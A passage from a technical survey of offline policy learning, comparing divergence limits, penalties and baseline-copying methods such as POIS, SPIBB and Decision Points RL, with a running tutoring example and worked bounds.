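which leaves a weight of 1 unchanged and never exceeds 1/λ. The learner sets λ from d2, n and δ. For 100 candidates in the running example, λ is about 0.02, and the rare action then adds only 0.005 to the estimate. The last column of the table gives the resulting penalties. For a single candidate the penalty is larger than Cantelli's, because the proof has a larger constant, but it grows only logarithmically as candidates are added.

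Sakhi and colleagues' logarithmic smoothing does better still. With the best λ for 100 candidates, its lower bound is on average at most 0.078 below the true return. So with a large candidate set, a learner that caps d2 must also cap the largest weight or use an estimator that shrinks large weights.

### What the limit does to the guaranteed gap

Suppose the tutoring service admits 100 candidates, all with d2 at most 4 and no weight above 10. It uses Bernstein's inequality and splits the failure probability of 0.05 equally between the lower bounds and the best candidate's upper bound. Each lower bound is then 0.084 below the estimate and each upper bound is 0.056 above it, so every interval is 0.14 wide.

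The guaranteed gap can't exceed this width. Let π′ be the candidate with the highest upper bound, apart from the chosen policy π̂. Since π̂ has the highest lower bound of all,

U(π′) − L(π̂) ≤ U(π′) − L(π′) = 0.14

The service therefore knows, before it looks at any scores, that its choice will be within 0.14 of the best candidate with probability 0.95. Without a limit on divergence, one candidate with an effective sample size of four could have an upper bound near 1, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

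The upper bounds need only the cap on d2. As Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, point out, weighted rewards are never negative, so their extreme values are all on the high side. One huge weight can make an estimate far too high, but nothing comparable can make it far too low. A standard inequality for non-negative variables gives

J(π) ≤ X̄ + √( 2 d2 ln(1/δ) / n )

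with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, this margin is 0.054, and it would be the same if some weights were in the thousands.

In the earlier example with four candidates, C was the pessimistic choice, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.66. D's d2 was about 64 times as large as C's, so a limit on d2 could easily exclude D and keep the others. That would reduce the guaranteed gap from 0.41 to 0.05, but it would also give up the possibility of choosing D.

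Excluding D gives no new information about D, whose return could still be 0.99. The service can now say that C is within 0.05 of the best of A, B and C, instead of within 0.41 of the best of A, B, C and D. It chooses C either way, because the pessimistic rule already rejected D. If the service has computed all four intervals, it can report both gaps so that readers can see how much of the improvement comes from leaving D out.

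A limit can also make the choice worse. Suppose D's interval ran from 0.68 to 0.98 instead. Without the limit, the service would choose D under pessimism, and the guaranteed gap would be zero because no other candidate has an upper bound above 0.66. With the limit, it would choose C, and its return would be between 0.02 and 0.40 lower. Wide intervals usually have low lower bounds, but a distant policy can be so good that even an imprecise estimate shows it is the best candidate.

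### Choosing well without a limit

If the aim is only to choose a good policy, theory gives little reason to exclude candidates far from the behaviour policy. How far a pessimistic learner falls short of the best candidate depends on how well the log covers that candidate. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) points out that, as a result, including a badly covered policy among the candidates does no harm.

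Earlier guarantees of this kind often came with a hidden limit. They assumed that π₀ takes every action with at least some fixed probability in every situation, which caps all the weights. Gabbianelli and colleagues remove this assumption with implicit exploration, which divides by π₀(a | x) + γ instead of π₀(a | x). The small constant γ lowers the estimates, and it lowers them most for candidates that favour rare actions. The learner then simply picks the candidate with the highest adjusted estimate. For K candidates and a suitable γ, the shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

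(2C + 1) √( ln(2K/δ) / n )

Here C is the sum over actions of the best candidate's ratio π(a | x) / (π₀(a | x) + γ) times the action's average reward, averaged over x. If the candidate that gives 60% of students worked examples were the best of 100, C would be about 2.2 and the shortfall at most 0.16, however far from π₀ the other 99 were. The service couldn't report this bound, though, because it doesn't know which candidate is best.

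Gabbianelli and colleagues warn that a large penalty for distance from the behaviour policy can outweigh the data, so that the learner chooses a policy that has never earned a reward over one with a good but uncertain estimate. They tested this on a letter-recognition dataset with behaviour policies that gave some actions probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. An older method, whose penalty sums the ratios π/π₀ over all actions, did well only with very careful tuning. Implicit exploration worked over a wide range of settings, as did a similar method that replaces small logging probabilities with a minimum value.

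### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

Many algorithms limit the KL divergence because it is easy to compute and optimise. For small, smooth changes to a policy, this is much the same as limiting d2. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* shows that all the Rényi divergences differ only by a constant factor near π₀. There, the chi-squared divergence is about twice the KL divergence.

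The agreement breaks down for rare actions. Suppose π₀ takes an action with probability 0.000001 and the candidate takes it with probability 0.01, with the remaining probability on a second action. Then

KL = 0.01 × ln(10,000) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.08

d2 = 0.01² / 0.000001 + 0.99² / 0.999999 ≈ 101

This candidate is much closer to π₀ in KL divergence than the one in the earlier table, whose KL divergence was 0.40. But its effective sample size is only 99, compared with 4,970. This is because the KL divergence uses the logarithm of the weight, about 9.2, while d2 uses the weight itself, 10,000. About 1% of logs with 10,000 decisions contain the rare action. If it appears once and earns a reward of 1, it adds 1 to the estimate.

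In this case the harm is mostly to the estimate, since an action taken 1% of the time can change the true return by at most 0.01. An estimator that shrinks large weights would lose little. Under a looser KL limit, gaps in the log can matter more. With a KL divergence of about 1.06, a candidate could take the same rare action 10% of the time. Its d2 would be about 10,000, making the log only as informative as a single trial. The action would be missing from 99% of logs, and no estimator could determine from those whether it earns 0 or 1, so the return would be uncertain by 0.1.

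A limit on the KL divergence bounds how far a candidate's return can be from π₀'s. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation is at most √(KL/2), so a candidate with a KL divergence of 0.08 has a return within 0.2 of π₀'s. *Offline Policy Optimization in RL with Variance Regularization* (Islam, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) uses the inequality to replace total variation with the KL divergence in a lower bound on a new policy's return. But this guarantee doesn't improve as the log grows, whereas with a cap on d2 and a suitable estimator, the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

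### Searching with a penalty on d2

A learner can also subtract a penalty for distance from each estimate instead of setting a fixed limit. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* turns its Cantelli bound into a search algorithm, POIS, which looks for the policy with the highest value of

X̄ − λ √( d2 / n )

The constant λ is √((1 − δ)/δ) times the largest possible return. POIS collects a batch of trajectories with the current policy, improves this objective in many small steps using the same batch, and then runs the new policy to collect the next batch. A learner with a fixed log can do only the first round.

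The algorithm has two versions. The action-based version changes the policy's probabilities for each action. The weight of a trajectory is then a product over all its steps, and the algorithm estimates d2 because computing it exactly would require knowing how the environment responds to actions. The parameter-based version draws the parameters of a deterministic policy from a normal distribution at the start of each trajectory and learns that distribution. The weight is then a ratio of two normal densities, whatever the length of the trajectory, and the algorithm can compute d2 exactly.

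In practice, δ is a tuning parameter rather than a failure probability. When the action-based version learned to balance a pole on a cart, δ = 0.2 kept the policy too close to the previous one to reach the optimum, while values near 1 let it move too far. The best setting was 0.4, which makes the penalty less than a third of its size at δ = 0.05. With δ = 0.4, the bound could fail 40% of the time even for a single policy chosen in advance. The search also compares many policies on the same batch without correcting for how many it compares, so the final value of the objective is not a valid lower bound.

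POIS was competitive as a search method. The paper compares it with TRPO and PPO, two popular algorithms that also keep each new policy close to the last. TRPO limits the average KL divergence, and PPO clips the weights of individual actions. In tests with simple linear policies and 20 runs per task, both versions of POIS clearly beat TRPO and PPO at balancing the pole on the cart, but both lost to them on the inverted pendulum task. The paper attributes the loss to the single weight for each trajectory, which prevents POIS from learning from good actions in a bad trajectory. *Importance Sampling Techniques for Policy Optimization* (Metelli, Papini and colleagues, 2020) later added a version that weights each reward only by the actions that came before it, and another that reuses trajectories from several earlier policies.

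Islam and colleagues instead penalise the variance of the weighted rewards. This targets the uncertainty more directly than the divergence d2, which only gives an upper bound on that variance. They found the penalty most useful when the data came from random behaviour or from a policy very different from the one being learned.

### When the divergence is part of the goal

Some applications, including the fine-tuning of language models, build the penalty into the goal itself. The learner then tries to maximise

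J(π) − D(π‖π₀) / η

where a larger η means a weaker penalty. If D is the KL divergence, the best policy has a simple form. In each situation, it multiplies π₀'s probability for each action by exp(η × average reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, no weight can then exceed e^η, which is 2.7 for η = 1 and about 22,000 for η = 10.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, prove that a learner can get within ε of the best value of this penalised goal with a number of logged decisions proportional to 1/ε, so halving ε takes only twice as much data. Maximising the return itself takes a number at least proportional to 1/ε². The penalty makes the goal curve downwards around its maximum, so a small error in the estimated rewards lowers the value achieved by an amount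 proportional to the square of the error.

The choice of divergence determines whether coverage matters. With the KL divergence, the number of logged decisions needed is proportional to η/ε times a coverage coefficient for the best penalised policy. Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable, because Zhao and colleagues also construct problems where every algorithm needs a number of decisions proportional to that policy's largest weight. Their algorithm fits a model of the rewards, lowers its predictions where there is little data, and computes the best penalised policy for the lowered predictions.

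With the chi-squared divergence, the coverage coefficient disappears and the learner doesn't need to lower the predictions. The same holds for any divergence whose function f is strongly convex, meaning its curvature never falls below some positive number. Such a penalty grows so quickly with the weights that both the best policy and the learned one stay where π₀ provides data. The KL function w ln w isn't strongly convex, because its curvature, 1/w, shrinks towards zero as the weight w grows.

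Zhao and colleagues checked these results in simulations and on a dataset of handwritten digits, using one behaviour policy that chose uniformly among the ten labels and another that chose the label 0 more than half the time. With the KL penalty, the behaviour policy made a considerable difference when there was little data. With the chi-squared penalty, the difference disappeared quickly as the data grew. Their theorems assume the true reward function belongs to a known class.

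These results are about the penalised goal, and a policy that is optimal for that goal can have a return well below the best. In the tutoring example with average scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, always giving a worked example has a return of 0.70. With a KL penalty and η = 1, the optimal policy gives worked examples only 24% of the time and has a return of 0.52. Increasing η to 10 raises the optimal policy's return to 0.64.

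To compare the learned policy π̂ with any candidate π by return alone, the learner has to add the candidate's penalty back:

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ ε + D(π‖π₀) / η

Getting the right-hand side down to 2ε requires η = D(π‖π₀)/ε. Substituting this into the chi-squared result gives a number of decisions roughly proportional to D(π‖π₀)/ε². This number again grows with the square of 1/ε. It also depends on coverage again, because D is now the chi-squared divergence of the candidate the learner wants to match, which is d2 − 1 up to a constant factor.

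## How far from the behaviour policy should candidates be allowed to go?

A tighter divergence limit narrows the confidence intervals but may exclude more good policies. The best limit depends on the size of the log and on how good the excluded policies are, but usually only the size of the log is known.

### Losses from exclusion and from measurement error

Let π° be the best policy of any kind and π* the best candidate within the limit. The shortfall of the chosen policy π̂ has two parts:

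J(π°) − J(π̂) = [ J(π°) − J(π*) ] + [ J(π*) − J(π̂) ]

The first bracket is the loss from excluding better policies. Widening the limit can reduce this loss but never increase it, and more data doesn't change it. The second bracket is the loss from measurement error inside the limit. The guaranteed gap is an upper bound on this second loss. It grows as the limit widens and shrinks as the log gets larger.

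Suppose the tutoring service is considering four limits on d2, each of which admits 100 candidates. The best policy overall has a return of 0.75, and the best candidates within the four limits have returns of 0.60, 0.67, 0.72 and 0.75. If the largest weights are small enough to ignore, Bernstein's inequality gives intervals about 6.8 × √(d2/n) wide, and the loss from measurement error is at most this width. The last three columns show the sum of this width and the loss from exclusion.

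| Limit on d2 | Loss from exclusion | Total, 10,000 decisions | Total, 100,000 decisions | Total, 1,000,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.246 | 0.180 | 0.160 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.216 | 0.123 | 0.094 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.302 | 0.116 | 0.057 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.543 | 0.172 | 0.054 |

The best limit rises from 4 to 16 to 64 as the log grows. A service that kept the limit at 2 would gain little from the extra data, because almost all of the remaining loss comes from excluding better policies.

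The service can't make this table because the second column depends on the returns of policies it has excluded. It can compute the interval widths before looking at any rewards. It may also compare the results under several limits before picking one, as long as the bounds hold simultaneously for all the limits. In this example, splitting the failure probability across four limits widens the intervals by about 12%.

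The totals are worst-case bounds, and a pessimistic learner with a valid interval for each candidate often does much better than these bounds under a loose limit. The size of the limit matters more when the learner lacks reliable intervals, which is common when the policy is a neural network.

### Mixing the new policy with the old one

High Confidence Policy Improvement, the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues that tests a single policy on held-out data, can restrict its search to mixtures of the initial policy π₀ and a new policy π:

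μ(a | s) = α π(a | s) + (1 − α) π₀(a | s)

Here s is the state, the situation in which the policy acts. If π₀ chooses an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixture chooses it with probability between 0.2 and 0.7, whatever the new policy is.

When π₀ also produced the log, the mixture's importance weight is 1 + α(w − 1), where w is the new policy's weight. The mixture's weight is therefore α times as far from 1 as w is, and its chi-squared divergence, the average squared distance from 1, is α² times the new policy's. In the earlier example, where π₀ gives worked examples with probability 0.2, a policy that always gives one has a chi-squared divergence of 4 and a d2 of 5. Mixing with α = 0.5 reduces the divergence to 1 and d2 to 2, so 10,000 logged decisions are equivalent to 5,000 direct trials instead of 2,000. The mixture's return is 0.605, halfway between π₀'s 0.51 and the new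 policy's 0.70.

Mixing the new policy with the behaviour policy π₀ can't fill gaps in the logged data's coverage. If π₀ never shows videos and the new policy does, the mixture's chi-squared divergence from π₀ is infinite whenever the new policy's weight α is above zero. A small α still limits the possible harm, because the mixture then rarely shows a video.

In a one-step problem, mixing a candidate with π₀, with weight α on the candidate, multiplies both the estimated improvement over π₀ and its sampling error by α, so it doesn't make an uncertain improvement any clearer. It does limit how much a search can fit noise in the log. Mixing helps more in long trajectories, where the importance weights of all the steps are multiplied together and a smaller α reduces the variance much faster than the improvement.

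Thomas and colleagues choose α by cross-validation, using only the search set:

1. They divide the search set into k parts, where k is 20 or half the number of trajectories, whichever is smaller.
2. For each α, they leave out one part, find the best mixture on the rest and score it on the part left out. The score is the same one that the algorithm uses to rank policies in its search. They repeat this for every part and average the scores.
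3. They pick the α with the highest average and search again on the whole search set.

These steps don't use the test set, so the guarantee still holds. Cross-validation reduced the data needed for the hill-climbing car from 900 trajectories to 400, although the paper doesn't show the results behind the second figure. With 400 trajectories, the search set has 80, so each of the 20 parts contains only four. Scores from so few trajectories are noisy, especially when α is large and the weights vary a lot.

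Cross-validation helped most when data was scarce. In the repeated version of the algorithm, Thomas and colleagues used it only until they accepted the first new policy. Using it after that made the algorithm much slower and improved the results only a little.

### A hard limit compared with a penalty

A learner can maximise the estimated return subject to a cap on divergence, or it can maximise the estimate minus a multiple of the divergence. The two are closely related, because any policy that maximises the penalised estimate also has the highest estimate among policies no further from π₀ than it is. In practice they differ because the cap or the penalty must be chosen before the sizes of the estimated improvements are known.

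Suppose π₀ chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the learner allows a chi-squared divergence from π₀ of at most 0.25. The learner then gives the action with the higher estimate a probability of 0.75, even if the estimates are 0.51 and 0.49. If it instead subtracts 0.4 times the divergence from the estimated return, it still chooses 0.75 when the estimates are 0.9 and 0.1, but only about 0.506 when they are 0.51 and 0.49. With the hard limit, the learner moves as far from π₀ as it can even when the difference between the estimates may be noise, while this penalty makes the change in probability proportional to that difference.

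A hard limit has the advantage of fixing d2, and hence the width of the intervals, in advance. A penalty also implies a limit, but a looser one. The learner moves away from π₀ only if the estimated improvement is at least as large as the penalty. If estimates lie between 0 and 1, a penalty of 0.4 times the chi-squared divergence therefore keeps that divergence below 2.5. Plain importance weighting can give estimates far above 1, and then a candidate's overestimated return can outweigh even a large penalty.

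The learner can limit the divergence in every state or only on average. An average limit lets the learner copy π₀ for most students and depart drastically from it for a few, about whom the log may contain very little. Mixing with a fixed α limits the change for every student.

### The objection to a fixed penalty on distance

Buckman and colleagues argue that a learner should avoid actions whose value it can't estimate well, rather than be penalised for distance from the behaviour policy. Some departures from π₀ lead to actions whose value the learner can estimate very precisely from the log.

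In the tutoring example, hints, worked examples and videos have average scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, and π₀ uses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose the learner subtracts from each candidate's estimated return 0.25 times its total variation distance from π₀, which increases by the amount of probability moved. The learner replaces videos with worked examples because this gains 0.3 per unit of probability moved, more than the penalty of 0.25. It keeps the hints because replacing them would gain only 0.2. The resulting policy has a return of 0.60, compared with 0.70 for always giving a worked example. Even a billion logged decisions, which would establish the three averages almost exactly, would not change the learner's choice.

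Buckman and colleagues compare two kinds of penalised score. Let E(π) be a bound on the error of π's estimated return, D(π) a penalty for its distance from the behaviour policy, and κ, between 0 and 1, the strength of the penalty. If the learner subtracts κE(π) from each estimate, then with probability at least 1 − δ

J(π°) − J(π̂) ≤ min [ J(π°) − J(π) + (1 + κ) E(π) ] + (1 − κ) max E(π)

where the minimum and maximum are over all policies. With κ = 1, the last term disappears, so the learner needs good data on only one good policy. If the learner subtracts κD(π) instead, then

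J(π°) − J(π̂) ≤ min [ J(π°) − J(π) + E(π) + κD(π) ] + max [ E(π) − κD(π) ]

As the data covers every policy better, E(π) goes to zero, and so does the first bound. The second bound approaches the minimum of J(π°) − J(π) + κD(π) over π, which is above zero unless the behaviour policy is optimal.

The distance penalty is a special case of the uncertainty penalty, in which the learner assumes the largest possible uncertainty about every action. Buckman and colleagues conclude that uncertainty-based methods are strictly better, because a learner can always replace this assumption with a tighter estimate. They also show that the method reduces to imitation when the distance penalty for changing an action exceeds the most that the change could gain.

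The first gridworld experiment used a log of 2,000 transitions, each a record of one step, and varied the behaviour policy from random to optimal. The second varied the size of the log from 1 to 200,000 transitions, with a behaviour policy that acted at random half the time and optimally otherwise. The results agreed with the theory. The uncertainty-based method approached the optimum as the log grew, while the distance-based method did somewhat better than imitation but did not approach the optimum.

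The experiments used four simplified Atari games, with 500,000 transitions each, and the only pessimistic method tested was a distance penalty. It did poorly in Freeway, where the unpenalised learner could come close to the optimum, and this illustrates the objection. However, the four games can't show that an uncertainty penalty would have done better.

Buckman and colleagues concede that in 2020 the only uncertainty estimate available for neural networks was the trivial one, which turns the uncertainty penalty into a distance penalty. They therefore accept distance penalties as useful in deep learning for now. A learner with a fixed log has to compare penalty strengths using estimates from the log, as Thomas and colleagues do with cross-validation, because it cannot try them in the environment.

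The objection is weaker against the penalty λ√(d2/n) that POIS uses. This penalty shrinks as the log grows, and d2 increases more when probability moves to a rare action than to a common one, whereas total variation increases equally in both cases. But d2 is an average over all states, so a cap loose enough to allow large changes in well-measured states also allows them elsewhere.

### Copying the baseline where data is scarce

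Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB), by Laroche and colleagues, answers the objection by setting a separate limit for each state and action. The learner counts how often each state–action pair appears in the log and picks a threshold m. If a pair appears fewer than m times, the new policy must give the action exactly the probability that π₀ gives it:

π(a | s) = π₀(a | s) if the log contains (s, a) fewer than m times

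The learner may redistribute the rest of the probability freely. Suppose that for one type of student, the log contains 60 hints, 35 worked examples and 5 videos, and π₀ uses them with probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. With m = 10, the learner must keep videos at 0.05. If worked examples have a higher estimated value than hints, it gives them the remaining 0.95. This is a large departure from π₀, but it affects only actions whose values can be estimated reasonably well from the log.

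For problems with several steps, the learner estimates the average reward of each state-action pair and the probabilities of the next states. It then finds the policy that performs best in this estimated environment while obeying the copying rule. The method needs to know π₀, but *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) replaces it with an estimate from the log.

The guarantee compares the new policy with the baseline. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and V the largest possible return. Multi-step problems often use a discount factor γ, below 1, which multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay. With probability at least 1 − δ,

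J(π̂) ≥ J(π₀) + [ Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π₀) ] − (4V / (1 − γ)) √( 2 ln(2SA × 2^S / δ) / m )

where Ĵ is the return in the estimated environment. The true improvement is therefore at least the estimated improvement minus an error term that shrinks as the threshold rises. The learner chooses m, so it can make the error term as small as it likes. But if m is very large, nearly every pair falls below the threshold and the learner returns the baseline.

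### How large the threshold has to be

Laroche and colleagues start from an older result about a learner that doesn't copy the baseline. It loses at most ζ relative to the baseline if every pair appears at least this many times:

m = 8V² ln(2SA × 2^S / δ) / ( ζ² (1 − γ)² )

The main test problem is a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, where the return is at most 1 and γ is 0.95. With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 8.2 million observations of each of the 100 state-action pairs.

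The SPIBB experiments mostly used thresholds m between 5 and 20. With m = 20, the error term in SPIBB's guarantee is about 128, although no return can exceed 1. The guarantee is therefore useless at the thresholds that work in practice, and the evidence that those thresholds are safe comes from the experiments.

The factor 2^S accounts for much of the threshold's size. It comes from a union bound over every possible set of next states, and because it appears inside a logarithm, the threshold grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. *More for Less* (2023) obtains smaller thresholds with the same guarantee for problems in which each action can lead to only a few states. In the grid, a move has at most four outcomes. If the learner knew which four, it could replace 2^25 with 2^4, which would lower the threshold from 8.2 million to 3.5 million.

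A sharp threshold also treats a pair seen nine times very differently from one seen eleven times. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) instead gives the learner a budget in each state. Moving probability to or from an action uses the budget in proportion to that action's estimation error. If this error shrinks with the square root of the count, the learner can move ten times as much probability for an action seen 100 times as for one seen once.

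### What the SPIBB experiments found

Laroche and colleagues repeated each grid experiment 100,000 times with new data and measured the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%. The baseline returned 0.4 and the optimal policy 0.6. Standard learning improved on the baseline on average but quite often produced a terrible policy, even from large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the logs, and the standard learner relied on what happened those few times.

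SPIBB avoided this. Even its worst runs roughly matched or beat the baseline, except for slight shortfalls when the threshold was low and the log had only ten trajectories. High Confidence Policy Improvement was nearly safe too, but it stayed well short of the optimum even with an allowed failure probability of 0.9, the best setting Laroche and colleagues found. A method that lowers the estimated reward of rarely seen actions matched SPIBB on average, but only at one setting of its penalty. With a slightly larger penalty it ignored the goal, and with a slightly smaller one it behaved like standard learning.

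A second version of SPIBB lets the learner reduce the probability of a rarely seen action but not increase it. In the student example, the learner could drop videos. This version has no proof of safety, because five bad results may be a coincidence and the baseline may be right to use the action. Yet in the grid it was safer than the original and had higher returns, probably because the actions a competent baseline rarely takes are usually bad. When a random policy collected the data instead, the original did slightly better.

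The quality of the baseline also determined whether caution helped. In randomly generated problems with 50 states, standard learning did better than SPIBB on small logs when the baseline was only slightly better than random, because a learner that copies a poor baseline gives up larger improvements. When the baseline was close to optimal, SPIBB was the only method whose worst runs were acceptable.

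Counting doesn't work directly when states are continuous, since the log may never contain the same state twice. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues counted nearby states, giving closer ones more weight, and used a neural network to estimate values. Standard deep learning from 10,000 to 30,000 transitions produced policies much worse than the baseline. SPIBB improved the average return with any threshold of at least 1, and also improved the worst 10% of runs with a threshold of at least 8. The theorem covers only exact counts in a finite problem, but the experiment shows that a rough measure of uncertainty can be used with a neural network to determine where the policy departs from the baseline.

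### Changing only a few decisions

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) presents Decision Points RL. In each state, its policy chooses among the actions that were taken there at least m times in the log and whose average return is at least as high as the baseline's average return from that state. If no action qualifies, the policy defers to the baseline. Training therefore doesn't require the baseline's probabilities, so the baseline can be a doctor whose decision rule nobody has written down.

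The guarantee is also tighter. Let C be the number of pairs that appear at least m times. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π̂) − J(π₀) ≥ −( V / (1 − γ) ) √( ln(C/δ) / m )

The size of the state space doesn't appear, because the learner never has to estimate the probability of every next state. It only has to check that each new action leads to at least as much reward as the baseline's usual behaviour. If this holds wherever the policy departs from the baseline, the policy is no worse than the baseline. For the 25-state grid with m = 20 and all 100 pairs above the threshold, the allowed loss is about 12, compared with 128 for SPIBB, but this is still far above the largest possible return. Reducing the allowed loss to 0.1 would take about 300,000 observations of each pair.

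Sharma and colleagues construct a problem in which one action leads to many different states with good outcomes, each of which appears rarely in the log. A learner that penalises uncertainty about rare states rejects the action, even though the log contains enough trials of it to show that its average outcome is good. Decision Points RL uses that average directly.

A second problem has ten actions. Eight are very bad, one is optimal, and one is a mediocre action that the baseline takes often. The learner keeps the mediocre action if the penalty for departing from the baseline is strong, and sometimes picks a very bad action if the penalty is weak. SPIBB didn't reliably find a safe policy here either.

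For continuous states, the method averages the returns of nearby states, and its guarantee subtracts an extra amount for the differences between neighbours. Sharma and colleagues tested this version on records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, with a threshold of 50. It was the only method with a higher estimated return than the doctors' own decisions. It deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time, so they could review the few changes it proposed before using them. However, the return was estimated from historical data. The continuous version also considers only one change at a time, with the baseline taking over afterwards, so it can miss improvements that require several new decisions in a row.

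### When the baseline itself is dangerous

SPIBB and Decision Points RL fall back on the baseline when data is scarce, which is safe only if the baseline is acceptable. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield, a rule that removes dangerous actions from both the baseline and the new policy.

The learner must be given the unsafe states, the target states and the possible transitions. It uses the log to put an interval around the probability of each transition. For each action, it computes the worst-case probability, within these intervals, of reaching the target without entering an unsafe state, assuming all later actions are as safe as possible. The shield allows the action if this probability is above 1 − θ, for a chosen risk level θ. SPIBB then copies the shielded baseline for state-action pairs that are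 rare in the log, and never uses an action the shield has removed.

If every state has an allowed action, with probability at least 1 − δ the policy uses only actions that also meet the requirement in the true environment. This is weaker than a guarantee that the policy enters an unsafe state with probability at most θ. Suppose θ is 0.2 and a policy repeatedly takes a shortcut with a 19% risk of disaster, although a risk-free route is always available. The shield allows each shortcut because the policy could take the safe route from then on. After five shortcuts, the probability of having avoided disaster is only 35%. The improvement guarantee is relative to the shielded baseline, which may have a lower return than the original baseline.

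Galesloot and colleagues tested shielded and unshielded methods on four problems, with 1,000 runs each and SPIBB thresholds between 3 and 7. Shielding helped most with small logs and in the worst 1% of runs. In a simplified Pac-Man game with about 118,000 states, the worst shielded runs were better than the average unshielded run at every log size.

The theorem probably explains little of the benefit on small logs. In the test problem with 50 states, ten observations of a pair give a margin of about 0.70 either side of each estimated probability. With intervals this wide, some states may have no action that meets the requirement. The algorithm then allows the actions that come closest, and the theorem no longer applies. The shielded methods are also given the unsafe states in advance, which is valuable in itself.

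### Combining an uncertainty penalty with a distance penalty

*Bayesian Conservative Policy Optimization (BCPO)* (Chatterjee, 2026) penalises both uncertainty about an action's value and distance from the behaviour policy. The method starts from a prior distribution over possible environments and updates it with the logged data. It scores each action by its average value under the updated distribution minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The learner maximises this score minus a KL penalty for distance from an estimate of the behaviour policy. A hard limit also keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

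The uncertainty penalty vanishes for well-measured actions, but the KL penalty doesn't. Even with unlimited data, a KL penalty of fixed strength leads at best to a reweighted version of the behaviour policy. Buckman and colleagues' objection therefore still applies unless the KL penalty shrinks as the log grows.

For finite problems, Chatterjee states that the pessimistic values are below the true values with high probability. By the main theorem, each update then raises a lower bound on the return, except for a possible loss from the change in policy. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, the return is at most 20, but the formula allows a loss of 113 if the average KL divergence from the behaviour policy and the limit on each update are both 0.01. Both would have to be less than a millionth to bring the loss below 1.

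The proof also has a gap. It needs each iteration to shrink errors by a factor of γ, but its own inequality gives γ(1 + b), where b measures the uncertainty about the next state. With γ = 0.95, errors are guaranteed to shrink only if b is less than about 0.053. In a problem with 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, that takes roughly 6,000 observations of every state-action pair. Chatterjee tested the method on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, with 3,030 logged transitions. Unstable learning coincided with growing uncertainty and drift from the behaviour policy, which suggests using both as signals to stop training early.

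### Moving the limit along with the policy

A learner that can collect new data can keep a tight limit on each update and still reach a good final policy. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) limits each update so that the ratio of every action's new probability to its current one lies between 2 − C and C, for some C between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, an action with probability 0.20 can move to between 0.16 and 0.24. The chi-squared divergence of a single decision is then at most 0.04, so data from the current policy is almost as informative about the new policy as direct trials.

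Repeating updates that limit divergence from the current policy provably never makes the policy worse and eventually leads to the optimal policy. This holds if the problem is finite, the initial policy gives every action some probability, and the value of each action under the current policy is known exactly. The limit slows learning but does not permanently rule out any policy, because it is measured from the current policy, which changes with each update.

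A second theorem covers a learner that uses a neural network to predict rewards and next states. The true improvement is at least the predicted improvement minus an error term, provided that no probability ratio reaches 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, an update may therefore raise a probability by only about 1% of its current value. The error term is proportional to the network's prediction errors on data from the current policy, multiplied by a factor that, for the same γ, grows from 200 to 299 as the largest ratio goes from 1 to 1.005.

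The practical algorithm replaces the hard limit with PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to exceed the limit but doesn't guarantee that the policy stays within it. Delgrange and colleagues tested it on 57 Atari games with added randomness, and it performed better than PPO overall. Like POIS, it collects new data after every update, so a learner with a fixed log can make only the first update.

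## Can the guarantee survive long sequences of decisions?

A course of treatment or a term of tutoring is a sequence of decisions, and each one changes the situations that follow. Importance weighting still gives valid bounds for such sequences, but after a few dozen steps the bounds are too loose to be useful unless the candidate is very close to the behaviour policy π₀. Methods based on value functions can avoid this problem, but they need assumptions that the learner usually can't check from the log.

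### How trajectory weights multiply

The weight of a trajectory is its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under π₀. The environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, so those probabilities cancel and only the action probabilities remain:

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / π₀(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_H | s_H) / π₀(a_H | s_H)]

The horizon H is the number of decisions in a trajectory. If the second moment of the weights, d2, is the same for each decision in every state, then d2 for the whole trajectory is that value raised to the power H.

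| d2 per decision | d2 after 10 decisions | d2 after 100 decisions | Effective sample size of 10,000 trajectories of 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3,700 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 13,800 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1,024 | about 10³⁰ | practically 0 |

With d2 of 1.1 per decision, 10,000 trajectories of 100 decisions each provide less information about the candidate than one direct trial of it. To keep d2 at 4 over all 100 decisions, the learner would have to hold it to about 1.014 per decision. If π₀ picks between two actions with equal probability, the candidate could then raise the probability of one action to only about 0.56.

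Better estimators don't remove the problem in general. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that the variance of general-purpose methods usually grows exponentially with the horizon, even when they combine weighting with a model of the rewards. However, it also notes that efficient methods exist if the log records every state that carries the long-term effects.

### An easy problem that defeats trajectory weights

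Jiang and Xie use a small example to show that the difficulty can come from the method rather than the problem. The example has one situation and two actions, neither of which changes the situation. The behaviour policy picks an action at random, and the candidate always takes the first.

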